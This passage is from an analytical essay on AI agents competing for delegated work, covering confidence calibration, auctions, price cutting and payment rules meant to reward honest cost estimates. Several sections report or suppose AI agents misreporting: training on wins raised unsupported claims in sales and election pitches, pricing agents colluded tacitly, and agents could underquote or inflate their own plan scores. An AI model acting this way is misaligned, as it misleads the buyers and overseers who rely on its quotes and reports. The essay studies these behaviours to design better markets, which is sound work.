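A buyer can also correct forecasts after receiving them. If one agent is right 70% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, and another is right 80% of the time when it reports 80%, the buyer should prefer the second. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) describes a system that makes this correction before assigning work. A planner divides a question into steps, each model reports its confidence for each step, and the system adjusts that confidence using results from earlier benchmark questions. It then subtracts an allowance for cost and picks the model with the highest score.

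The correction cut Grok 4.1's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 percentage points to 2. Zhou and colleagues also ran the auctions on raw confidence, with two models competing for each kind of task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Best single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
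| Exam questions | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| Scientific programming | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| Questions about scientific papers | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| Mathematics with images | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

On four of the five tasks, asking the models which of them should do the work gave worse results than always using the better model. This is stronger evidence that overconfident bids misdirect work than the live MarketBench trial provides, although the mathematics competition had only 30 problems. The system's score of 71.9 on exam questions also depended on being given the correct answers as it went along, and without them it scored 70.7.

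The correction helped least with scientific programming. Zhou and colleagues had trained it on programming competitions, and they think the difference between the two kinds of work limited the gain. A buyer whose jobs differ from those in the agents' records would face the same problem. Zhou and colleagues suggest defaulting to the strongest agent in such cases, or requiring a larger lead before sending the work elsewhere.

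### Judging a plan instead

Another option is to ignore the stated odds and judge each agent's plan for the job. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four Qwen3 models of different sizes write a short plan for each task. Each model then scored every plan, including its own, from 0 to 5. The system combined these scores with a measure of how much information the plan seemed to contain, then subtracted an estimated cost based on the plan's length and the model's price per token. If an expensive model was ahead, cheaper ones could revise their plans after seeing past winners and losers.

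The plan-based system used the largest model 52% less than a buyer who always chose it, and cost 35% less. Accuracy rose from 63.8% to 67.3% on search tasks and from 58.4% to 61.1% on programming. None of the four existing routers tested beat the largest model's overall accuracy. One of them solved 6.3% of the hardest programming tasks, compared with 22.8% for the largest model and 26.1% for the plan-based system. However, Alazraki and colleagues report cost as an average price per million tokens, so a buyer would save less per job if the smaller models used more tokens.

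Fradkin and Krishnan object that this is not literally a market, because the agents did not price their own cost and chance of success. The agents also had nothing to gain from winning. If they had, an agent could have scored its own plan 5 and its rivals' plans 0, or written a misleadingly short plan to appear cheap.

### Markets and central routers

Given these results, why should a buyer ask agents for bids at all? An example illustrates Fradkin and Krishnan's answer. Suppose a finished job is worth $10. A cheap agent costs $1 per attempt and can do half the jobs. A strong agent costs $3 per attempt and can do 80% of them, independently of which ones the cheap agent can do.

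| Rule | Average value per job, after costs |
|---|---|
| Always use the cheap agent | $4.00 |
| Always use the strong agent | $5.00 |
| Run both on every job | $5.00 |
| Market, each agent knows which jobs it can do | $7.30 |
| Market, both agents always claim they can do the job | $4.00 |

The market does best when the agents know their limits, because the cheap agent takes the jobs it can do, the strong agent takes the remaining jobs it can do, and neither attempts jobs that both would fail. If both agents are always confident, the cheap one wins every job, and the buyer would do better with a fixed rule. Bidding can help even when the agents' knowledge is imperfect, but only if they know something the buyer doesn't.

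A central router can use agents' records to compare them all on one scale, and it has no reason to exaggerate. But it may lack local information. An agent's chance of success depends on its tools, files and earlier work as well as its model, and perhaps only its operator knows about these. Fradkin and Krishnan's essay gives the example of a research question in a chat that began three weeks earlier and has since split into several versions. A router would need all of that context to assign the next task well.

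*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) adds that a router must study every new model, and that the buyer who runs the router bears the risk of failure while knowing less than the model's provider. In the paper's auction, providers submit a predicted chance of success and a cost, and the winner's payment depends on how the buyer grades the answer. The auction beat five central routers on all six benchmarks, though its lead on one was only 0.0003 on a quality scale where the best scores were around 0.9.

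This is only limited evidence that local knowledge helps. The providers' predictions came from small networks trained on past results, which a central router could have used too. When Chen, Xin and colleagues gave providers extra information by looking up similar past questions, quality rose by at most 0.02. Quality rose much more only when they mixed the correct outcome into the forecast.

A central planner can also be expensive. In a 15-task test described in Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*, a market of three models scored 7.2 out of 10 for $1.34, and a strong model working alone scored the same for $1.69. A planner that divided the work among others and reviewed it scored 6.7 and cost $5.33. The essay attributes the market's success to retries by different models, since the bidding itself was poor. The planner did much more than choose an agent, so the result isn't evidence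 against a simple router.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) makes a theoretical case for bidding. When several agents value a job almost as much as the best one does, competition limits the loss from assigning it to the wrong agent. But agents in the paper bid according to their expected reward and cost, which the MarketBench models could not forecast.

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, avoided this problem by using a small network attached to each agent, instead of the language model, to forecast what a task was worth. The network learned from the profits and losses of earlier tasks. On a research task, a market of agents running a small Gemini model succeeded 73.4% of the time. A single agent succeeded 48.4% of the time with the same model and 78.8% with a stronger Gemini model, at about ten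 times the market's cost.

The market still relied on a central model to rate each agent's relevance to the task, and these ratings accounted for nearly half of the market's computing cost. With a different learning method, the market succeeded only 40.0% of the time, so bidding did not guarantee a good allocation of work.

Fradkin and Krishnan also propose combining markets and routers. Agents would submit bids, and the buyer would weight each bid by the agent's record, including the accuracy of its past forecasts. In *DEALS* (2026), which has no central controller, agents pass tasks to neighbors based on their workload and verified success rate on each type of task. A new agent has no record, so the buyer must rely on its claims or pay for trial jobs.

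## Price cutting and false claims when AI agents compete

An agent can improve its chance of winning a job by lowering its price or by making a false claim. Suppose an agent expects the billing repair to cost $8 and would normally quote $11. If it cuts the quote to $9, its operator gives up $2 of profit to the buyer. This is ordinary competition, and the price would be an underquote only if it were below $8. If the agent instead keeps the price at $11 but claims a 95% chance of success when it expects 75%, its operator gives up no profit and the buyer takes on a risk it doesn't know about.

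Experiments with competing language models have found a lot of price cutting and some false claims. Few of these experiments could have detected a quote below cost, because either the work cost nothing or the rules banned such bids.

### A job market where the work is free

In each round of AI-Work, the simulated job market, an agent either bids on up to five jobs or trains one of its skills. A round offers up to 16 jobs, and one agent can win at most three. Every job has a public budget. The winner receives its full bid however well it does the work, but good work raises its reputation and helps it win later jobs. Agents can see who won earlier jobs, but in the standard version they can't see what anyone bid.

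Chiu and colleagues had eight language models compete for 100 rounds alongside two simple programs with fixed bidding rules. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Bids won | Average winning price, as a share of the budget | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.6% | 0.55 | $727 |
| GPT-5 | 58.9% | 0.74 | $703 |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.8% | 0.78 | $649 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.1% | 0.87 | $587 |
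| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.6% | 0.86 | $212 |

GPT-OSS-120B bid far lower than the other agents and won nearly everything it bid for. This shows aggressive price cutting, but it can't be used to judge underquoting, because agents in AI-Work pay nothing to do a job and so can't bid below cost. Chiu and colleagues list computing costs among the things their model leaves out.

If the work had cost more than roughly 6% of the budget and the bids had stayed the same, GPT-5 would have ranked above GPT-OSS-120B. Dividing earnings by average price suggests that GPT-OSS-120B won jobs with budgets totaling about $1,320, and GPT-5 about $950. At a cost of 30% of the budget, GPT-OSS-120B would have kept about $330 and GPT-5 about $420.

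The market's rules strongly affected prices. When Chiu and colleagues revealed the winning prices from the previous round, agents undercut them, and the average winning bid late in the game was 0.61 of the budget, compared with 0.71 when those prices were hidden. Prices fell in every version of the market they tried. Agents also bid lower when clients cared more about price. As the weight on price rose from 0.1 to 0.9, ordinary agents cut their bids from 0.91 of the budget to 0.67.

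Chiu and colleagues found that GPT-5 agents charged more and won a larger share of their bids when a prompt told them to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead. These agents won 59.5% of their bids at an average of 0.82 of the budget, compared with 44.3% at 0.77 for GPT-5 agents with a standard instruction to reason step by step.

Chiu and colleagues also tried paying each winner its bid multiplied by a quality score between 0 and 1. Agents start with a skill of 0.4, so a new agent that wins with a $10 bid can expect about $4. One round of training raises its skill to 0.46 and its expected pay to $4.60. Under a flat fee, the same training would not raise the agent's pay until its reputation improved. Linking pay to quality raised the clients' average utility from 0.31 to 0.66. If utility accounts for what clients paid, part of the gain comes from paying less for poor work.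 Agents also trained more on average, though this effect varied with how the reputation system worked.

Agents in AI-Work submit only a list of jobs and prices. They can't describe their skills or promise a result, so the experiment can't show whether competition makes them lie.

### Selling too cheaply while still making a profit

In Bazaar, a pricing benchmark from the payments company Visa, doing the work does have a cost. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) had a language model compete with three rule-based sellers for 24 customers over about 79 rounds. For each customer, the model chose a version of the product and a price. It knew its own costs but had to learn each customer's preferences by seeing which offers won. About halfway through, half of the customers changed their preferences without warning.

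Profit depended more on what a model charged than on how often it won. Across the models and reasoning settings, total profit had a correlation of 0.99 with profit per sale and 0.88 with the win rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 77.9% of the auctions and made $1.83 per sale, earning $2,614 in total. Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting won 67.8% but made $2.39 per sale, earning $2,976, which was still less than a third of what a seller could have earned with hindsight.

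Ahmed and colleagues split the missing profit into what a seller missed by losing customers it could have won and what it missed by undercharging the customers it won. The table compares GPT-5.4 at two reasoning settings.

| | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total profit | $266 | $1,936 |
| Auctions won | 36.2% | 76.0% |
| Profit missed on lost sales | $7,703 | $1,570 |
| Profit missed by charging too little | $3,054 | $5,058 |

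Ahmed and colleagues conclude that reasoning turned the model from a seller that loses customers into one that underprices. The totals support this, but the model also made about twice as many sales with reasoning. Across 24 customers and 79 rounds, it made roughly 690 sales without reasoning and 1,440 with it, so the profit it missed per sale fell from about $4.45 to $3.51. Reasoning seems to have improved its pricing too, though much less than its ability to win customers.

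Underpricing in Bazaar means charging less than the customer would have paid, so the seller earns less than it could have and the buyer saves money. The rules required every bid to cover the seller's cost, so the benchmark can't show lowballing.

The closest thing to it was an offer of the most basic product at exactly its cost. Judging by their written explanations, models made this offer for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly used it to give up on a customer (59% of cases), while 40% to 60% of such offers from the Grok models were experiments to learn about the market. A buyer who saw only a very low price could not tell whether the seller was giving up, experimenting, or trying to win the sale at any price.

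### Competition that removes the profit

Competition between identical agents should push the price down to their expected cost. Gemp and colleagues consider this extreme case, in which agents compete with exact copies of themselves. In their setup, agents buy the right to work on a task, but the reasoning also applies to agents that sell their work. If two identical agents each expect the billing repair to cost $8, both bid $8 under a second-price rule. The winner receives the other's bid, also $8, and makes no profit.

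Gemp and colleagues argue that such a market would not last. An agent that expects no profit has no reason to take the risk of entering, and an operator that adds a copy of its own agent only competes with itself. The argument is theoretical, and they did not test a market of exact clones. In their experiments, agents differed in their running costs, prompts or access to data, and those that took an active part earned a profit, which shrank as more agents joined.

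An agent that bids exactly its expected cost is not underquoting, but it has no margin to absorb an error in its estimate. Price cutting can therefore expose underestimates that a margin had hidden.

### Sellers that went below cost

The clearest evidence of prices below cost comes from a simulated shop market in *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), a project separate from Visa's. Five firms, all run by one language model, sold the same product for 365 simulated days. Each firm started with $500 and paid $1 per unit of stock and $2 a day in overhead. Customers looked at three randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest.

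| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

According to Karten and colleagues, the Gemini firms undercut each other until they were selling below the cost of their stock. Each firm's instructions stated that cost, so a wrong estimate can't explain the low prices. After most of the firms had failed, the survivor charged more than three times its unit cost. This resembles predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out its rivals and then recovers its losses by overcharging. But the results don't show that the firms planned this, and most of them failed before they could recover their losses.

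The firms could also lose money while charging more than the $1 that each unit of stock cost them. The market had about 30 purchases a day, so a firm with an equal share sold about six units. Its overhead was about 33 cents a unit, so it had to charge about $1.33 to break even. A firm that considered only the cost of its stock would make the same mistake as an agent that quotes for tokens and leaves out the engineer's time. The rules also taxed the firms' cash, which made it harder to save for bad days.

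Bankruptcy is therefore an imperfect measure of selling below cost. A firm could also fail by buying more stock than it sold. Karten and colleagues told some or all of the firms never to charge less than their costs, including overhead. When customers compared three firms, giving all five firms this instruction reduced the bankruptcy rate among Gemini firms to 7%. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms still went bankrupt, whichever model ran them. Either the agents disobeyed the instruction or something other than selling below cost bankrupted them.

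With three runs per setting, each bankruptcy rate is based on only 15 firms. Still, the large differences between models suggest that competition doesn't automatically lead to below-cost pricing. Sonnet's firms faced the same customers and costs but settled on a price almost twice their unit cost.

More comparison shopping hurt the sellers. This matters for delegated work because a buyer's agent can collect dozens of quotes with almost no effort. But a shop knows what its stock cost before it sets a price, while an agent bidding on a repair has to guess what the job will cost. The experiment shows that some models will sell at a known loss, but not how they would quote for a job whose cost is uncertain.

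### Prices that stay too high

Other experiments found overpricing instead of price cutting. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two language models set prices for competing firms over many periods. Each model was told to maximize its firm's long-term profit, and after each period it saw both prices and its own sales. The models could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they soon settled on prices well above the competitive level.

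Small changes to the instructions affected pricing. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and the firms then earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. Another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, and prices were then lower, though still above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues attributed part of the effect to the models' reasoning about avoiding price wars. They reset a session to an earlier point and replaced the model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session. The model then charged substantially more than it had the first time. The models' prices were also consistent with punishment, in which a firm responds to a rival's low price by keeping its own prices low for several periods. In an August 2026 update, the main results held for GPT-5.2, and the models behaved similarly in first-price auctions.

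This kind of collusion needs firms that meet repeatedly and can see each other's prices. It could arise among a few operators with public price lists for the same kind of repair, but not among thirty agents that submit sealed bids for a single job, because none of them could punish a rival for bidding low.

Visible prices helped two sellers keep prices high in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, whereas they led agents in AI-Work to undercut each other. AI-Work had more competitors, which makes cooperation harder, but the experiments also differed in many other ways. An operator can't predict from either result what its own agent will do in a different market.

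### Habits that ignore the rules

Models may also bid badly because they carry over a habit that suits a different kind of auction. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models in second-price auctions. Three bidders competed to buy an item, and each knew what it was worth to them, from $0 to $49. The best strategy is to bid that value, but all four models bid below it on average, by between $0.50 and $5.30.

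Each model wrote a short plan before it bid. Many of the plans proposed bidding below the item's value to keep a profit, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids, as in first-price auctions. GPT-4o planned to do this about as often in second-price auctions (68%) as in first-price auctions (66%).

For an agent that sells work, the equivalent habit is to add a margin to its cost, which would make its quotes too high. Claude 3.5 Haiku often made the opposite mistake, planning to bid above the item's value in about a quarter of its auctions, compared with less than 3% for the other three models. A buyer that bids above value to improve its chance of winning makes the same error as a seller that bids below cost.

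The models' average error rose from $3.16 to $3.93 when the prompt asked them to consider what other bidders might do. Newer models seem less prone to these mistakes. Zhu and colleagues report that more capable models already bid close to the truth. A reviewing model found that 45% of the newer models' plans explained why truthful bidding is safe, compared with 2.7% of the older models' plans.

### What buyer agents respond to

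An agent gains from a low price or a false claim only if buyers respond to it. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues, describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers used to study how buyers choose. Customer agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for one of the proposals they received.

All the models strongly tended to accept the first proposal. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. If buyers of delegated work behave the same way, agents have less reason to cut their prices and more reason to answer at once. They could still underquote by mistake, because an agent in a hurry has no time to examine the job.

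The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the customers, for example with invented credentials and reviews. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attempts, but some smaller open models paid more to the businesses that made false claims, so whether lying is profitable depends partly on which model the buyer uses.

*Agent Bazaar* tests buyers in a used-car market with 12 sellers. A single operator controlled some of the sellers, advertised poor cars as good ones, and replaced any seller account whose reputation fell too low. It took less than 5% of the revenue when it controlled three sellers, and 10% to 17% when it controlled nine, depending on which model the buyers used. The buyers avoided most of the fraud, but their purchase attempts also fell from about ten a round to six. False claims can therefore reduce honest sellers' business even when buyers don't believe the claims.

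Karten and colleagues instructed the dishonest sellers to lie, so this market says nothing about whether agents would start lying by themselves.

### False claims after training on sales

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a model wrote several pitches for a real product based on its description, and other language models, playing customers, chose among them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. A separate model checked the trained model's pitches for claims that the product description did not support.

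They ran the same kind of experiment with election campaigns and social media posts. The table shows the largest effects the paper highlights, as relative changes from the models' behavior before training.

| Task | Gain in success | Increase in false content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% | 22.3% |
| Social media | 7.5% | 188.6% |

The models had instructions to be truthful and stick to the facts they were given, but training on success made them less compliant. The training did not reward lying directly, but customers could not check a pitch against the product, so a false claim that sounded good could win without penalty.

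The sales result is modest. With a 14% relative increase, a model that had made misrepresentations in 10 of every 1,000 pitches would make them in 11 or 12. The result also doesn't show that the false claims won the sales, because training may have made the pitches more vivid and detailed, with errors as a side effect. Both the customers and the judge were language models, which may respond to pitches differently from people spending their own money.

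A buyer who accepts a quote of 400,000 tokens will eventually see the bill, whereas the simulated customers who received the sales pitches never saw the product. Feedback from bills could discourage false quotes, but only if it is used to train the agent.

### Would training on wins teach underquoting?

The concern is that enough training could teach an agent to quote too little. A low quote makes an agent more likely to get the job, so if training rewards the agent for getting jobs, it strengthens whatever led to the low quote. If someone else pays for the overrun, nothing in the training pushes the quote back up.

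An agent could underquote without intending to. Training on wins equally rewards an agent that sincerely underestimates its costs and one that knows the true cost and hides it. A low quote could therefore be an honest error or deliberate lowballing, and a client couldn't tell which from the quote alone.

A simple example shows how much an agent's best quote depends on the reward. Suppose an agent that quotes q dollars wins with probability 1 − q/20, so it always wins at $0 and never wins at $20. The agent knows what the job will cost. Under metered billing, the operator charges its actual cost plus 25%. The table gives the quote that earns the highest average reward.

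| What training rewards | Best quote if the job costs $8 | Best quote if the job costs $12 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | $0 | $0 |
| The price of each job won | $10 | $10 |
| Profit under a fixed price | $14 | $16 |
| Profit under metered billing | $0 | $0 |

An agent trained to win jobs quotes as little as possible. Real buyers would distrust a quote of zero, so the agent would learn the lowest quote they would believe. An agent trained to maximize revenue ignores its costs and quotes $10 either way, which loses money on the more expensive job. AI-Work rewards its agents for revenue. An agent trained to maximize profit under a fixed price quotes above its cost.

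The last row is the most troubling because the operator has not been careless. It trains its agent on real profit, but the profit on each job is 25% of the actual cost regardless of the quote, so quoting low brings in more jobs without reducing the profit on each.

#### Does a low quote win the job?

The first step holds when buyers compare prices. In AI-Work, agents lowered their bids as clients gave more weight to price, and in *Agent Bazaar* the cheapest visible firm always made the sale. It holds less well when buyers take the first offer or rely on reputation. A forecast of effort or success also has to be believable. Such claims can matter as much as the price when buyers use them, as in Fradkin and Krishnan's live trial.

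#### Does the reward follow the win?

Whoever trains the agent chooses whether to select for wins or for profit. Winning is a tempting measure because the operator learns the result at once, while profit becomes clear only when the job is finished. It is also a reasonable guide to profit in some markets, as the 0.88 correlation in Visa's benchmark suggests. But selecting for wins would favor Gemini 3.1 Pro over Claude Opus 4.6, and selecting for profit would do the reverse.

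El and Zou show that rewarding success can change what a model claims. By contrast, Gemp and colleagues' bidding networks learned from profit net of computing costs, and in the successful markets they left a margin.

Training can push bids in the wrong direction even when the reward is sensible. Gemp and colleagues found this with PPO, one of the learning methods they tested, which compared each profit with the agent's recent average. As competition increased, the agent needed to bid more to win. But a higher bid earned nothing if it lost and less than before if it won. Both results counted as failures, so the agent drifted toward bids that were too low to win. In an auction for work, the same mistake would push quotes up, so training errors don't necessarily favor underquoting.

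None of these studies examines how companies train the agents they sell. An operator could produce the same effect without training, by trying several prompts and keeping the one that wins most often.

#### Does someone else pay for the overrun?

When a job costs more than the agent quoted, the buyer pays the difference under metered billing, and the operator pays it under a fixed price. If the operator includes that cost in the agent's reward, the argument that competition trains agents to underquote fails. But a company could pay for every overrun and still reward its agent for winning contracts without counting the overruns, because one team records the contracts and another pays for the computing.

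Karten and colleagues found that a different reward can stop destructive price cutting. They trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to run a firm that holds its price above cost. They rewarded it for keeping the market healthy as well as for its own results, so losses counted in training. Before training, when the model was only instructed to hold prices, 21% of firms survived. Afterward, 87% survived and the price settled near $2, twice the unit cost.

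The argument is therefore strongest for token forecasts under metered billing, and weakest for fixed prices when training counts the full cost. Each step of the argument has some support, but the evidence comes from separate experiments on shops, sales pitches and simulated jobs. None of them tested whether an agent trained to win contracts would quote less than it expected to spend.

### Comparing beliefs with bids

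These studies mostly concern products and bargaining, where agents either know the relevant cost or have none, so the studies can't distinguish honest errors from deliberate low bids. A few experiments come closer to doing so by comparing an agent's private figure with its bid.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports a test in which two small Llama models took part in the same auction 30 times each. The winning bidder had a private valuation of 90. With Llama 4 Scout, the winning bid was exactly 90 every time. With Llama 3.1 8B, it matched the valuation only once and ranged from 75 to 100. The average gap was less than 1, so the second model would look almost perfectly truthful from the average alone. The auction chose the right winner in all 60 runs, even when the winning bid wasn't truthful.

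Mistakes in extracting bids from responses can distort measures of truthfulness. In the study's first run, Llama 4 Scout appeared less truthful than it was because the software read the first number in each response as the bid, and that number was often part of the model's numbered reasoning.

When the plans that Zhu and colleagues collected named a dollar amount, the models' bids almost always matched it, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The models' mistakes were therefore usually already in the plan. This suggests that an agent that intends to bid low may say so if asked for its plan.

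But a model's written plan does not record everything that influences its bid. Zhu and colleagues added a short explanation that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what it pays. The average bidding error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 plans repeated the point. An agent's private estimate could be just as incomplete, and a gap between its estimate and its quote might have a cause that can't be seen in either figure.

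In both experiments, the researchers told the agents what the item was worth. An agent bidding on a repair has to estimate the cost, and its estimate may change when it knows that rivals are bidding. Competition could then lower the estimate as well as the bid, and comparing the two during the auction would show no gap.

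## Payment rules that reward an honest estimate

A buyer can't see an agent's private estimate, but it can choose a payment rule under which the agent earns most by reporting that estimate honestly. Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. A mechanism determines from the agents' reports who does the job and what each agent receives. A good mechanism can remove the incentive to underquote deliberately. If an agent's estimate is sincerely wrong, the mechanism can't correct it but may make the operator pay for the mistake instead of the buyer.

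### Second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, where the lowest rival bid sets the price, an agent that knows its cost gains nothing by bidding below or above it. If the billing repair will cost $8, a bid of $10 changes the outcome only when the lowest rival bid falls between $8 and $10, and the agent then loses a profitable job. Its best bid is $8 whatever its rivals bid, so it doesn't have to predict their bids.

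An honest bid can still be best when the cost is uncertain. If the repair will cost $4 or $12 with equal chance, the average profit at a price of r is r − $8, so $8 is still the best bid for an operator that cares about average profit and can't abandon the expensive job. The argument fails when all bidders share the same uncertain cost. In the earlier example with five honest bidders, the winner received about 90 under the second-price rule for work that cost 100. Each agent would have to add about 10 to break even, but 10 is the right amount only if the other four add it too, so the best bid again depends on guesses about rivals.

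Uncertainty does more damage under some other rules. Feige and Tennenholtz, in *Mechanism design with uncertain inputs (to err is human to forgive divine)*, consider players who report the lengths of their jobs to a scheduler, which tries to finish as many jobs as possible by a deadline. A truthful mechanism achieves the best possible result if the players know the lengths, but no mechanism can guarantee any fixed fraction of that result if they are even slightly unsure.

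A second-price auction can also pick the wrong agent when the winner may fail. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three agents and a job worth 210 to the buyer.

| Agent | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Average value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 90% | 129 |

Agent 3 should do the job, but agent 1 has the lowest cost and wins. Paying only on success doesn't change the winner, because the agents then bid their cost per success, which is 60 for agent 1 and 67 for agent 3. Agent 1 would be the right choice if the buyer could keep trying at no extra cost until a repair worked. With a single attempt, the bids don't account for the 210 that the buyer loses if the job fails.

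The buyer could instead ask each agent for its chance of success, hire the most reliable one and pay it a fixed sum if it succeeds. But Porter and colleagues point out that if attempts cost nothing, every agent will claim to be certain of success.

### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a reward for forecasts that is highest on average when the forecaster states its true belief. The Brier score is one, with a lower score earning a higher reward. If an agent believes its chance of success is p but states q, its average squared gap is

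p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The agent can't change the last term, and (q − p)² is smallest when q = p.

Some reasonable-looking rewards are not proper. Suppose the buyer pays a dollar multiplied by the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome. An agent that believes its chance of success is 80% earns 68 cents on average by saying so and 80 cents by saying 100%.

The penalty must also be large enough to deter exaggeration. If the buyer deducts $10 times the squared gap, an agent that puts the probability at 75% but claims 95% loses an average of only 40 cents by exaggerating. And because the rule rewards agents for stating what they believe, an overconfident agent that believes 95% will still say 95%. It will lose money, but the buyer will have received a bad forecast.

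### Charging for errors in a cost estimate

One rule for cost estimates comes from Soviet factories, where managers used to get easy targets by understating what they could produce. Under a reform that began in 1971, a factory could choose its own target, and its bonus depended on both the target and the result. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out when a factory does best by choosing an honest target, and noted that the same scheme could elicit cost estimates from contractors on cost-plus terms.

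Suppose the buyer repays whatever the agent spends on tokens and adds a flat fee. From the fee it deducts

b × estimate + a × overrun − g × saving,

where g is less than b and b is less than a. The overrun is how far the cost ends above the estimate, and the saving is how far it ends below.

Consider what happens if the agent raises its estimate by one unit. If the cost ends up above the estimate, the agent pays b more for the estimate and a less for the overrun, so it gains a − b. If the cost ends up below, it pays b more and receives only g more for the saving, so it loses b − g. Let F be the chance that the cost is no higher than the estimate. The agent should keep raising its estimate until the two effects balance:

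(1 − F)(a − b) = F(b − g), so F = (a − b)/(a − g).

With g = 0.2, b = 0.6 and a = 1.0, F is one half, so the best estimate is the median cost. Raising a to 1.4 makes overruns more expensive, and the best estimate rises to the amount that covers the cost two times in three.

The buyer therefore has to decide which figure it wants. For the skewed costs described earlier, with a median of $6 and an average of $9.89, the average lies at about the 69th percentile. Setting a = 1.5 would elicit the average, but the buyer could choose that rate only if it already knew how skewed the costs were. Weitzman suggests setting the rates in proportion to what the errors cost. A buyer whose work stops when the money runs out should set a high value for a, and a buyer that can't do much with an unexpected saving should set a low value for g.

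A risk-averse agent will give a higher estimate than the formula implies, to avoid the charge for an overrun. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977), a comment on Weitzman's article, develops this case further.

### Menus of contracts

Reichelstein (1982), in *Incentives in Government Contracts*, studied this problem in public purchasing. Reichelstein and Kent Osband later looked for payment rules that elicit the expected cost, however skewed the costs are. One such rule is a menu in which the buyer repays the actual cost, and the estimate the operator chooses sets both a fee and the operator's share of any overrun or saving. In the example below, an estimate of m brings a fee of (200 − m)²/400 and a share of 1 − m/200. The last three columns show the operator's average earnings.

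| Estimate | Fee | Operator's share | Expected cost 80 | Expected cost 100 | Expected cost 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 36 | 60% | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 100 | 25 | 50% | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| 120 | 16 | 40% | 32 | 24 | 16 |

An operator earns the most by choosing the estimate that matches its expected cost, whatever that cost is. An operator that expects a cost of 100 could get a fee of 36 by claiming 80, but it would then pay 60% of an average overrun of 20, which leaves 24. The calculation uses only the average cost, so the buyer doesn't need to know how costs vary around it.

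Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed a theory of such menus for regulated firms. In their model, a firm knows how efficient it is and can reduce its costs through effort, while the buyer sees only the final cost. Efficient firms choose a high fee and bear a large share of the cost, so they have the strongest reason to economize. The buyer pays for this by letting them keep extra profit, like the operator with an expected cost of 80 in the table. The theory assumes that the buyer can verify the final cost and knows which costs are likely and how hard they are to reduce. It also assumes that the firm cares only about its average profit.

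The buyer must also keep its word once it sees how much an efficient firm has earned. Garrett gives the example of British utilities, which the government privatized in the 1980s and regulated under rules meant to reward efficiency. Public anger at their profits later led the Blair government to impose a windfall tax. An operator that expects a buyer to do something similar has less reason to reveal that its costs are low.

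### When the estimate also decides who gets the job

The rules so far apply to an agent that already has the job. If the agent must compete for the job on its estimate, it may gain more from winning with a low estimate than it loses through the charge for underestimating.

With rates of g = 0.2, b = 0.6 and a = 1.0, a known cost of 100 and a flat fee of 90, an honest quote leads to a deduction of 60 and a profit of 30. A quote of 80 leads to deductions of 48 for the estimate and 20 for the overrun, a total of 68, so profit falls to 22. But if the lower quote raises the chance of winning from 50% to 75%, expected profit rises from 15 to 16.5.

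To deter this quote, the added charge would have to exceed 10, because an agent that earns 20 and wins 75% of the time averages 15, the same as with an honest quote. The buyer could multiply all three rates by 1.5 and increase the flat fee so that an honest agent still earns 30. This would raise the added charge to 12 and still elicit the median. Smaller cuts might remain profitable. If every unit off the quote adds 1.25 percentage points to the chance of winning, a quote of 95 wins 56.25% of the time and earns 27, or 15.19 on average. An honest quote earns the most on average only if each unit of understatement costs the agent at least 0.75. That threshold depends on the agent's profit and on how strongly a lower quote affects its chances, and the buyer may not know either.

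A Brier score has the same weakness. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so a small exaggeration adds very little to the penalty, while the chance of winning may rise in direct proportion to the exaggeration. Suppose an honest forecast gives an agent a 50% chance of winning a job worth $3 to it, and each extra point of claimed confidence adds two points to that chance. If the buyer deducts $20 times the square of the exaggeration, the agent does best to exaggerate by about 16 points. If the buyer raises the $20 to $200, the agent still does best to exaggerate by about 3 points.

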